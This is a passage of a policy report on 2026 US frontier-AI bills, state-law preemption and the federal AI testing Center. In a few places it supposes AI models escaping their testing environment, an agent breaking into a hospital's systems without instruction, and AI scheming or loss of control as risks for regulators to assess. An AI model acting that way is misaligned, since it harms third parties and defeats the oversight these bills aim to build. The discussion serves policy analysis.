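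*The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* cited Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's startup, as a company that the June draft might miss for this reason. A laboratory can raise billions and build a very capable model before it has anything to sell. A dangerous model could cause harm even without customers, because someone could steal its weights or it could escape its testing environment.

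The FRONTIER Act only partly solves this problem, because a company counts as a large developer only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion and earned nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It would have to report incidents and could receive an emergency order, but it wouldn't need a safety framework or an audit.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no revenue test, so Northgate and Larkspur would both have to submit their models to the Energy Department. Cantwell's standards would apply to systems that could cause catastrophic harm, so they could cover a small company with a dangerous model. If Northgate's and Larkspur's models were both covered, MONITOR would make both companies wait for approval, and SAFE would place government evaluators in both. Waiting would probably hurt Larkspur more because it has little other income while a new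 model is unreleased.

### Disclosure or approval

The June draft relies on disclosure. The July bill adds a power to stop models in an emergency, while MONITOR and Cantwell's framework would require a developer to get clearance before each release. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer release a model unless the Secretary finds an imminent danger, whereas MONITOR would prohibit release until the government agrees. A model whose danger is uncertain could therefore be released under the FRONTIER Act but held back under MONITOR.

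Obernolte defends the lighter approach by arguing that regulation has to keep up with AI "without undermining American innovation". His bill therefore saves its heaviest duties for a few very large developers. A licensing system could delay harmless models along with dangerous ones, especially if the agency had too few staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) described a related trade-off in another proposal, which would require the Center to evaluate each model before release but let the developer go ahead after a deadline even if the Center hadn't finished. A deadline protects companies from delay, but it also means an understaffed agency will let models through unexamined.

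Supporters of approval argue that disclosure leaves too much to the companies. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs said when she announced the SAFE outline. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and other organizations asked that the government, not the companies, set binding standards (ARI, 2026). They argued that lawmakers can't currently tell whether companies are keeping even their own safety commitments.

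The yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act would address that last complaint, but not the demand for government standards. The Under Secretary could require each framework to cover certain subjects and specify how, but each company would still choose the level of risk at which it would hold back a model. An IVO could criticize that choice but not overrule it.

In October Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, so it disagrees with the sponsors of the frontier AI bills mainly about how easily officials could use that power.

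### Private auditors or government testers

The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills rely on private organizations, while SAFE and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill rely on government staff. The usual reason for using private auditors is expertise, since they can pay staff more than federal agencies can. Several auditors could also try different testing methods. Maloy, who sponsors a bill with government testers, argued for outside scrutiny in general, saying that companies should have to show "they've done their homework" before a model goes into wide use.

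But private auditing of this kind barely exists. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act seem to have doubts about how it will develop, because the bill requires the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditing agency, to report yearly on whether there are enough IVOs and whether they are independent of the AI industry. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so the government could test their models itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new private industry could. An IVO that lost one of these laboratories as a client by being strict might lose a fifth of its possible business.

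Government testers don't depend on developers for income, but they work for officials whom the president appoints. An administration that thought safety fears were exaggerated could tell them to look less closely, or leave posts unfilled. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), written in September before he introduced his bill, Schiff favored "truly independent monitors" inside the companies to evaluate and report risks. He thought only a law could extend such monitoring to every company.

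The strongest arrangement might have private auditors do regular assessments and government testers check some of their work. The FRONTIER Act would do a little of this by letting the Under Secretary order a special assessment at any time to check an earlier finding. But an IVO would do that assessment too, so the government would still depend on private testers to evaluate the model.

### Who pays when a model causes harm

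SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an AI agent working for one company broke into a hospital's computers without anyone telling it to, the hospital could seek damages from the agent's developer. The FRONTIER Act would let governments fine developers for failing to report or cooperate, but it wouldn't give victims such as the hospital a new way to recover their losses.

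The case for liability is that it works even when regulators miss something. A developer knows far more about its model than any official does, and the prospect of paying for damage gives it a reason to look for problems that no rule covers. The Institute for Security and Technology described liability for severe harms as the backstop for the other duties in the proposal it examined. Hawley's planned liability bill gives the idea some Republican support.

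Liability also has drawbacks. A developer can't foresee everything its customers will ask an agent to do, and it might withhold useful features to avoid lawsuits. It also might not be able to pay for the damage from a disaster. Larkspur, with $60 million in revenue, couldn't cover even $1 billion in property damage, the threshold at which the bills treat a risk as catastrophic. A company that would go bankrupt after either a $1 billion disaster or a $100 billion one has little financial reason to guard against the larger. Liability therefore suits harms like the hospital break-in better than catastrophes, which have to be prevented.

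### Limits on the pace of development

SAFE is also the first bill to directly address how fast AI capabilities grow. It would let the Center require a company to set and follow limits on the growth of its models' capabilities, or on the inputs used to develop them. The Center could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues concluded that the Center could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research and development, in which AI systems build their successors with little or no human involvement.

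People who want such limits worry that testing can't keep up. An IVO's six-month report may describe a model that the company has already replaced, and the problem gets worse if AI systems speed up the research. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Rep. Whitesides's office presented as a response to that statement, would direct the Center to track how much AI research AI systems can do on their own, but it would not limit that research.

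Opponents of any limit fear that American companies would slow down while Chinese ones didn't, and that the country would lose the lead Trump wants to protect. Officials could limit inputs such as computing power, which are fairly easy to measure, but a company with better methods can get more capability from the same amount. A limit on capability itself would address the danger more directly, but it would need tests that companies couldn't easily game. Tracking self-improvement first would help officials develop those tests, but if Congress only required tracking, it would have to pass another law before anyone could act on the results.

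Hashim mainly criticizes SAFE for the 18 months before most of it takes effect, which he called "a very, very long wait" given the pace of AI. Frontier developers could release several generations of models in that time. The sponsors can reply that a new regulator has to hire evaluators and write standards before it can enforce them, and that the Secretary's emergency power would cover the worst cases in the meantime. The first IVO assessment under the July FRONTIER Act could take even longer.

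But the Secretary would have to know about a danger before stopping it. Until the evaluators arrived, officials would depend on the companies, outside researchers and whistleblowers to tell them what unreleased models could do. Congress could reduce this risk by starting incident reporting early, without rushing the standards. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would create a system within 180 days to receive those reports.

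## The dispute over state AI laws

Congress has failed to agree on a federal AI law mainly because of a dispute over preemption, which means using federal law to override state laws or to bar states from regulating a subject. Republican leaders and much of the technology industry want one national rule. Many Democrats, state officials and some Republicans won't give up state protections for a weak federal law. In 2025, supporters of preemption tried to include it in a budget bill and then in a defense bill. After both attempts failed, Trump signed an executive order. The main bills of 2026 would override fewer state laws, but their sponsors still disagree about whether to override any.

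### One rule or fifty

In their June op-ed, Obernolte and Trahan argued that the risks of AI cross state lines and that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough" (quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). This is a good argument for a national minimum, but it isn't a reason to stop states from requiring more protection.

Supporters of preemption usually point to the cost of state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated that a federal override would leave the government about $600 billion better off by 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the group's assumptions about how much state laws slow companies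 down. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general. Overriding only the laws on frontier developers would save far less, because there are just three, they are similar, and developers can mostly satisfy them by following the strictest.

The industry also dislikes having to fight AI laws state by state. In May 2026 CCIA asked Connecticut's Democratic governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it.

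Opponents think preemption would remove the only protections that exist. Brad Carson, a former Democratic representative who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called it a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. He said the June draft would turn a floor of state protections into a federal ceiling. The leaders of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union gave the draft a "hard no", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". Republican legislatures have also passed AI laws, including many of this year's chatbot laws, so a Republican who votes for preemption may be overriding party colleagues at home.

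### The ten-year moratorium

The House passed the first version of preemption in May 2025, in a large budget bill. The measure would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The Future of Privacy Forum explained that states could still have passed laws that made AI easier to build or use. The measure would have put almost nothing in place of the state rules it blocked.

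The Senate was considering the budget bill under reconciliation, which is limited to tax and spending measures. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the moratorium so that states would have had to pause their AI laws to receive certain federal broadband funds.

Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Cruz then negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted exceptions to protect children and musicians. She soon withdrew her support and joined Maria Cantwell in moving to strike it from the bill. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

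Not every senator who voted to remove the moratorium opposed preemption. Cruz himself voted to remove it after his deal collapsed. But Republicans couldn't save the moratorium even though they held 53 seats and needed only a simple majority.

### The defense bill and the December order

In November 2025, House Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the NDAA, the annual defense bill. Trump supported them, declaring that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", as Jung recounted. But Democrats, state attorneys general and some Republicans objected, and the defense bill usually needs votes from both parties. In early December the leaders left preemption out and said they would look for another bill to attach it to.

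Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11. Because a president can't repeal a state law, the order told federal agencies to put pressure on the states in other ways, mostly by March 11, 2026. Jung described what had happened by late June:

- **Justice Department:** It had to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and did so on January 9.
- **Commerce Department:** It had to list "onerous" state laws and make those states ineligible for part of the federal broadband money. It had published neither the list nor the funding notice.
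- **Federal Communications Commission:** It had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models within 90 days of Commerce's list, so it was still waiting.
- **Federal Trade Commission:** It had to explain when its power to punish deceptive practices overrides state AI laws. It had missed the deadline.

The task force's first success came in a lawsuit that Elon Musk's xAI filed on April 9 to block Colorado's law on AI discrimination. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Three days after that, the court blocked enforcement completely. Colorado then replaced the law with a narrower one.

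Jung doubted that lawsuits could stop states from regulating AI. Each suit can attack only one law, and the challenger has to prove that law unconstitutional. The department had relied on xAI to bring the Colorado case and would find it harder to sue alone. Colorado also gave way quickly, whereas a state proud of its law, as California is of SB 53, would probably fight for years.

On March 20 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The December order had already called for a legislative proposal, so the White House probably never expected lawsuits to be enough, though Jung saw the March request as a change of strategy.

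Blackburn's position is a better guide to what a compromise might need. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reported that she called for "one federal rulebook for AI" in March 2026, eight months after she helped defeat the moratorium. Her draft would impose a legal duty of reasonable care on AI developers and require safeguards for children. According to her office's summary, the draft would also override state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. She was willing to accept preemption if Congress replaced the state protections with federal ones.

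Jung thought that even Todd Young and Cantwell's bill to codify the Center could implicitly override state laws by letting federal agencies take over the whole field of AI regulation. That seems unlikely, because a company can usually follow both the Center's voluntary practices and a binding state rule.

### Why "specifically regulating" is uncertain

The June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, was Obernolte and Trahan's first attempt to trade federal duties for preemption. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The ban covered every AI model, while most of the federal duties applied only to frontier developers. States would have kept their general laws, such as those on fraud or civil rights, and could still have regulated AI systems after deployment. DLA Piper noted that the draft's reporting and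 audit requirements would also have expired after three years, so unless Congress acted, states would have regained control and the federal rules would have ended.

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan said the draft would "federalize" some state laws and preempt others. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) puts the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois in the first group, whose duties the draft would have turned into similar national ones. The second group includes California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. But Roll Call pointed out that the draft itself didn't distinguish between the two groups. States would have lost the power to enforce either kind of law. The Washington Examiner, however, wrote that the draft wouldn't override Illinois's law.

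Much of the confusion comes from the word "specifically". Bullock found no existing preemption law that used the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have had no direct precedent. He compared it with wording that they have interpreted:

| Wording | Which state laws it overrides |
|---|---|
| "Relating to" a subject | Any law that refers to the subject or has a connection with it |
| "Specifically regulating" it | Uncertain, but probably laws that in practice control it |
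| "Expressly regulates" it | Only laws that name the subject and regulate it in their text |

Bullock expected courts to look at what a state law does as well as how the legislature worded it. He relied mainly on *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a case about California's ban on selling certain pork. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and California argued that it was only regulating sales. The Supreme Court held that the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate. Otherwise, a state could regulate slaughterhouses in any way it liked by banning the sale of meat from those that didn't comply.

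The same reasoning could apply to AI. Suppose a state banned companies from offering a chatbot unless its developer had trained it to refuse certain requests. The law's text would regulate sales, but a company could comply only by changing how it trained the model. Bullock thought a court would probably override such a law, even though the draft promised to preserve state rules on deployment.

The draft defined development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including training it, fine-tuning it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* objected that models keep changing after release, because companies fine-tune them and build them into other products. If a state ordered a company to fix a chatbot already on sale, and the fix required more fine-tuning, the state could say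 it was regulating deployment. The company could reply that the corrected version was a new model it hadn't deployed yet.

Lawyers therefore disagreed about which state laws the draft would override. DLA Piper thought it would not affect chatbot laws, while Bullock thought it might override some of them. He was almost certain that it would override AB 2013, Colorado's replacement law and a Texas law that, among other things, bans developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material.

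He was more concerned about laws that states hadn't passed yet. He argued that state legislators regard the three frontier laws as a start and will want to do more as models become more dangerous. The draft would have stopped them through 2029. Future laws also give companies a reason to want preemption, because those laws could cost them much more than today's, which cost relatively little. Bullock suggested clearer language limiting preemption to subjects that the federal law also regulated, and thought most AI safety groups would then drop their opposition.

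### The FRONTIER Act's narrower bar

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosures and outside audits related to catastrophic risk, or for incident reporting. States could still regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, protect children from it, and set rules for their own agencies.

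Participating state attorneys general could also sue over violations of the federal duties, but they couldn't bring a case while the US attorney general had one pending over the same violations. California still couldn't write rules stricter than the national ones.

In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson objected that the July bill's preemption would begin immediately, while the market for federal auditors would take years to develop. The bill would take less power from states than the June draft, but he noted that its preemption, unlike the draft's, had no expiration date.

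Carson also worried that courts might apply the clause to laws protecting patients and consumers. The third area, incident reporting, is the most likely to cause this because it covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" in general, while the first two cover only catastrophic risk. If a state required the developer of a diagnostic system to report errors that had injured patients, the developer could argue that federal law blocked the requirement, even though such errors are not catastrophic. Congress could fix this by limiting the third area to catastrophic risk as well.

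The word "new" is ambiguous too. California could argue that SB 53's duties aren't new, because they took effect before the federal bill. But the bill bars states from enforcing such requirements as well as adopting them. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53 and the New York and Illinois frontier laws as the kind of statute the clause targets. A court would probably conclude that Congress meant to override these laws.

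### Trahan's federal floor

On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would replace this clause with "floor preemption". Broadband Breakfast reported that state laws more protective than the bill would survive. By November 29 she hadn't released the full text.

A federal floor sets a national minimum and lets states demand more. Federal medical privacy rules work this way, so hospitals must follow both the national rules and any stricter state ones. AI developers in states with no frontier law would gain new duties, while those covered by California's law would keep any duties that went beyond the federal ones.

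The main difficulty is deciding which law protects people more. Courts can easily compare two reporting deadlines, but audits are harder to compare. A state audit might examine cybersecurity in detail and ignore biological weapons, while a federal audit does the reverse. Unless the bill explained how to compare them, a company might have to pay for both audits or go to court over which one applied.

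### Four state laws under four clauses

The table below shows the differences using SB 53, AB 2013, Illinois's audit rule and a typical companion-chatbot law, which requires a company to tell users that they are talking to software and to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm. The moratorium column uses the ten-year House version, and the last column assumes that Trahan's revision keeps the July bill's federal duties.

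| State law | 2025 moratorium | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, on safety frameworks and incident reports | Blocked for ten years | Overridden for three years | Main duties overridden permanently | Stronger parts survive |
| AB 2013, on training data | Blocked for ten years | Overridden for three years | Probably survives | Probably survives |
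| Illinois's audit rule | Blocked for ten years | Overridden for three years | Overridden permanently | Survives where it is more protective |
| Companion-chatbot law | Blocked for ten years | Partly uncertain | Survives | Survives |

Under the moratorium, SB 53 would never have taken effect. Under the June draft and the July bill, companies would instead have federal duties similar to SB 53's, though the July bill would probably leave California's whistleblower protections in place because they fall outside its three areas. Under a federal floor, a developer would follow the stricter rule on each point. For example, it would usually have to report incidents within the July bill's 72 hours rather than California's 15 days, but it would have to report those involving imminent danger within California's 24 hours.

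AB 2013 shows how much narrower the July bill is than the June draft. The law applies to developers of any size, and Trahan's office said the June draft would spare startups and open-source developers from it. But smaller companies would have had no federal duty in its place, so the public would have lost their disclosures. The July bill covers disclosures about training only when they relate to catastrophic risk. AB 2013 would probably survive, because it is mostly useful to people who want to know whose work or data a company has used.

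The July bill would replace Illinois's yearly audit with a federal one and add checks by licensed auditors for the biggest developers. But it would override the Illinois rule at once, and the first report from a licensed auditor might not arrive for two years. If federal law set only a floor, Illinois could keep its audit in the meantime. Afterward, a court might have to decide whether the state's audit still added anything to the federal checks.

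The chatbot law's first requirement would survive the June draft, because a company can display a notice without changing its model. The second is less certain to survive, because it depends on how a company could stop harmful replies. If a filter added after release were enough, the rule would look like regulation of deployment, but if the company had to retrain the model, the June draft might override the rule. The July bill removes most of this doubt, since it doesn't define self-harm as a catastrophic risk and it specifically protects laws about harm to minors. But if the state also required developers to report every case in which a chatbot had encouraged an adult to self-harm, the bill's loosely worded provision on incident reporting could still override that requirement.

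### Whether a floor can win Republican votes

A federal floor would meet the strongest Democratic objection because states could keep their current laws and pass stricter ones. Democrats could then vote for a modest federal law without giving up stronger state laws. A floor would also settle Carson's complaint about timing, since stricter state laws would stay in force while federal officials wrote their rules.

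But a federal floor would remove the main benefit that industry wanted. A frontier developer would have to follow federal rules as well as any stricter state ones, and New York could add more next year. Broadband Breakfast asked whether a floor would leave companies with "the same patchwork". A company already covered by the state frontier laws could face a slightly heavier burden than it does now. Companies might still benefit if a strong federal law persuaded states to stop passing their own, but no state has promised to do that.

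Obernolte's absence from the revision suggests that the floor loses political support. He supported the 2025 moratorium, and the revision drops the uniform rule he gained in his bargain with Trahan. He may not have rejected the revision, since he and Trahan were still talking in December, but no Republican has joined it so far.

Some Democrats may also regret losing the uniform rule. In the announcement from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsored the July bill, praised it for setting uniform standards instead of a 50-state patchwork.

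Republicans who oppose preemption, such as Roy, may not make up for any lost votes. Someone who wants Washington to leave the states alone may also oppose federal rules for companies, and the revised bill would still create federal duties and penalties. Celeste Maloy, who sponsors the SAFE AI Act, is the best evidence that a Republican can accept a law without preemption, but she is only one member. Hashim and colleagues say her bill would leave stronger state laws in force.

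A floor therefore makes a bill easier for Democrats to support and harder for most Republicans. A bargain closer to the July bill seems more likely to attract both parties. Congress could override state laws only on catastrophic risk, delay the override until federal audits were working, and let it expire after a few years unless Congress renewed it. Anthropic has asked for something similar, arguing that courts should read preemption narrowly and resolve doubts in favor of the states. Under such a bargain, developers would get one rule on the subject that matters most to them, and Illinois could keep enforcing its audit requirement until a federal auditor had started work.

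## The future of the AI Safety Institute

Democrats and Republicans agree much more about the Center, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, than about state laws. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted 29–0 to write the Center into law, but by early December the bill wasn't known to have reached the House floor. In the meantime, the Center lost its director and got its third name in three years. Members of both parties want the government to be able to test advanced models, but they disagree about how much power, money and independence the testers should have.

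### Three names and no statute

The Biden administration created the U.S. AI Safety Institute in 2023 and put it inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. According to a NIST news archive, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named its first leaders, including former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. The institute drafted guidance to help developers evaluate and reduce the risks of their models and convened a consortium of outside organizations. It had access to a company's models only if the company agreed.

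Officials could set the institute up quickly because they didn't ask Congress, but a later administration could close it just as quickly. In 2024 members of both parties tried to prevent this. The Senate Commerce Committee approved by voice vote a bill to write the institute into law, MeriTalk reported, and Obernolte sponsored a companion bill in the House. Both bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2025, though neither had lost a floor vote. Trump's election in November 2024 probably hurt their chances, since he had promised to revoke Biden's AI order and many Republicans had little reason to make an institute created under Biden permanent.

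In *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST*, Baksh (2025) reports that Obernolte told a House hearing in February 2025 that "we're going to try again this year". Reports of planned layoffs at the institute appeared the same month. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, objected that eliminating the institute "would do nothing to make U.S. AI companies more competitive" (Fortune, 2025).

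The new administration kept the institute but changed its purpose. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Robertson, writing for The Verge, described a shift in focus from overall safety to national security risks and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Lutnick also wanted the Center to ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

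In September 2026, Trump issued an order on calling AI "Super Intelligence". NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) carried the new term within a day, and by November the Center's name had changed again to match.

| Name | Short form | Used from |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. AI Safety Institute | AISI | 2023 |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | CAISI | June 2025 |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | CAISSI | Fall 2026 |
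| Center for AI Security and Innovation | CAISI | Only if the House bill becomes law |

Congress's 2026 spending law provided up to $10 million for the Center, but FedScoop noted in June that the Center still lacked formal authorization. No statute would require a replacement if the Commerce Secretary closed it.

### The committee vote of June 25

Obernolte introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, on June 18, two weeks after he and Trahan released their much larger draft. Three other Republicans and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, joined him as original sponsors. The text posted before the committee's vote, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would do the following:

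- **Place and leadership.** The Commerce Secretary would set up the Center inside NIST within 60 days and appoint a director within three months.
- **Testing.** Developers could sign voluntary agreements for classified and unclassified tests of national security dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Center would also evaluate models from foreign adversaries and compare them with American ones.
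- **Coverage.** The director would have 180 days to define a "covered frontier system" by its capabilities. The bill sets no computing threshold.
- **Experts.** The Secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal hiring rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns.
- **A seat at the table.** The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy, and the director could send recommendations straight to the National Security Council.
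- **Limits.** The Center would have no power to write or enforce rules, and the whole section would expire after five years.

The bill would codify the Center for only five years, although people often describe codification as making it permanent. If Trump signed the bill in December 2026, the Center would lose its legal basis in December 2031, less than three months into fiscal year 2032, the last year for which the bill authorizes money. The Commerce Department could still keep the Center running, as it does now, but Congress would have to act again to protect it.

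The House Science Committee said it adopted a substitute version with technical changes and then approved three amendments by voice vote. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, added work on standards for AI agents. Foushee added research on explaining how AI systems reach their outputs. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, assigned the Center to track autonomous AI research and development.

The members put off the debate over funding. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for 2027 through 2032, twice what Congress appropriated for 2026. Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and offered two amendments, one to raise it to $100 million and another to remove the limit of 15 experts. He withdrew both, telling colleagues that nobody could yet say how much the Center needed and that they would have a better idea when the bill was ready for the floor, Roll Call reported.

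The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, also wanted more funding. In the *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, he said the right amount was perhaps even higher than the amendments proposed. But he didn't want a funding increase to "undermine future progress on the bill".

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, gave a likely reason for his caution. Two people familiar with the discussions said that a procedural rule kept the bill from exceeding the House Appropriations Committee's ceiling, then $20 million, and had stopped the larger amendments before anyone formally introduced them. The official record in House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*, however, lists both of Obernolte's amendments as "offered and withdrawn". Either way, no member had to vote on $100 million, so the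 unanimous vote reveals little about how much the parties would spend.

### Where the bills stand now

The American Institute of Physics' tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists the committee vote as the House bill's latest action and shows five Republican and two Democratic cosponsors. The bill will expire in early January unless it becomes law.

The Senate has a counterpart bill with different text. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, introduced S. 3952 on February 26 with Marsha Blackburn and the Colorado Democrat John Hickenlooper. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), went to the Commerce Committee. In September PolicyRisk's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* still listed its status as "introduced", so it had made less progress than its 2024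 predecessor.

The Senate bill would give the Center a broader but vaguer job. Its mission would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. Its 17 listed functions range from testing for cyber weaknesses to listing occupations that need more AI training. The House bill concentrates on measuring security risks and testing frontier models. If both chambers passed their own versions, negotiators would have to choose between the two purposes and the two names for the Center.

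### Safety or security

Biden's Commerce Department put "safety" in the institute's name, and the present administration removed it. The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* interpreted the change as a sign that the administration preferred light, innovation-friendly rules. People who prefer the security mission argue that the government should focus on dangers that only it can assess, such as foreign spying and attacks on infrastructure. Babin recommended the House bill partly because it would support the administration's plans to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks.

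Those who prefer the safety mission worry about harms that don't threaten national security. Foushee proposed that the Center assess AI's risks to children, but she withdrew the amendment. Under the posted text, the director could study "any relevant" AI system, so the bill would allow such an assessment but not require it.

This disagreement matters less than the names suggest, because the two missions need many of the same tests. A model that can plan a cyberattack is a security risk if a foreign government uses it and a safety risk if it acts without instructions. A committee with a Republican majority also accepted Whitesides' amendment, which covers AI systems that conduct their own research, a central concern of safety researchers. Two people familiar with the Center told Transformer in July that its staff were still testing frontier models much as they had under Biden.

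### Voluntary standards or regulatory power

Neither codification bill would let the Center punish a company or stop a release. The usual argument is that developers share more with testers who can't use the information against them. A developer might hand over an unreleased model to learn about its flaws, but would hesitate if doing so could start an investigation.

Both bills would also restrict what officials may do with information from companies. The House bill would bar any government in the United States from regulating an activity using information about it that a developer gave the Center. The Senate bill would let only the Center and the company see material the company considers confidential, although the Center could release combined data that didn't identify anyone.

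These protections could hinder the government in an emergency. Suppose a developer's files showed that its model could disable a power grid. Under the Senate bill, the Center apparently couldn't show the files to the NSA. Under the House bill, it could share them, but the Commerce Department might be unable to base export controls on them, as it did on other evidence in the Fable case. It's unclear whether the House bill treats the results of the Center's own tests as information that the company "shared". Congress could fix these problems with an exception for imminent danger.

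Critics of the voluntary approach object that the Center's findings have no legal force. Transformer noted that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has to listen to the Center. Cantwell seems to have moved toward this view. In February she sponsored a bill for voluntary standards, but by October she wanted models to pass an independent audit against NIST's standards before release, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

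Some of the industry opposes giving the Center even limited regulatory power. The Great American AI Act would have the Center license the private auditors that check large developers. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, said this "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets, the Washington Examiner reported. H.R. 9363 includes no regulatory power, so companies have much less reason to fight it, which probably helped it win every vote in committee.

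### Inside NIST or outside it

The Software & Information Industry Association wants the Center to stay in NIST. In a statement included in *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), published by the Office of Sen. Todd Young, the association called NIST "uniquely positioned" to develop guidance and benchmarks. NIST has long experience in measurement and generally doesn't regulate the companies it works with, so it suits a center that depends on their cooperation.

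NIST would be a less suitable home for a center that licensed auditors or enforced rules, and the Great American AI Act would move the center elsewhere in the Commerce Department. Transformer reported that some members of the House Science Committee have considered moving it to another department. They worry that Commerce's duty to promote economic growth could conflict with a tester's duty to report dangers. The Energy Department already has national security laboratories and supercomputers, while the Defense Department knows more about military use and the State Department knows more about diplomacy.

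Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department for their testing program. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the department's staff would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control, attacks on infrastructure and scheming by AI systems. The department's laboratories have facilities that the Center lacks. But the department would have to build the relationships with developers that the Center already has, and some of the Center's specialists might leave instead of transferring.

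H.R. 9363 postpones the choice. Under the posted text, the Commerce Secretary "may" study whether to move the Center within the department or make it a separate agency there, but is not required to. Any such study must go to Congress.

### Money and staff

The Center has a very small budget for its task. Transformer put its funds this year at about $15 million, counting the $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The UK's equivalent, the AI Security Institute, had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press, counting only the appropriation, put the Center's budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

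The House bill's $20 million would be only a third more than the Center's actual funds this year. Bullock told Transformer that the bill would let the Center do its current work "a little bit better, and a little bit more". Obernolte's $100 million would have put the Center's funding slightly ahead of the British institute's. Congress would still have to appropriate either sum. The loan covers only two years. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, offered an amendment on funding and the reimbursement of loans, but withdrew it too.

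The shortage may already be affecting the Center's results. The technical documents published with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the Center with none. The Center may still have found some, since a company might leave out classified or confidential findings.

A larger role would worsen the Center's staff shortage. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that mandatory testing would work only as well as the Center's staff and tools allowed. If five developers released models in the same month, 15 specially paid experts would have to split their time among five sets of tests. Obernolte wanted to lift the cap so that the Center could hire enough experts for its mission, though he acknowledged that the right number wasn't yet clear.

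Almost nobody in this debate defends the Center's current budget. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give it more money and support, and Babin and Obernolte agree. The obstacles are the House's spending limits and competition with other programs for the same money. Bullock expects that to change only after something frightening happens, when there might be "a lot of interest in suddenly beefing up CAISI".

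### Independence from the White House

Administration officials intervened in the Center's work repeatedly during 2026:

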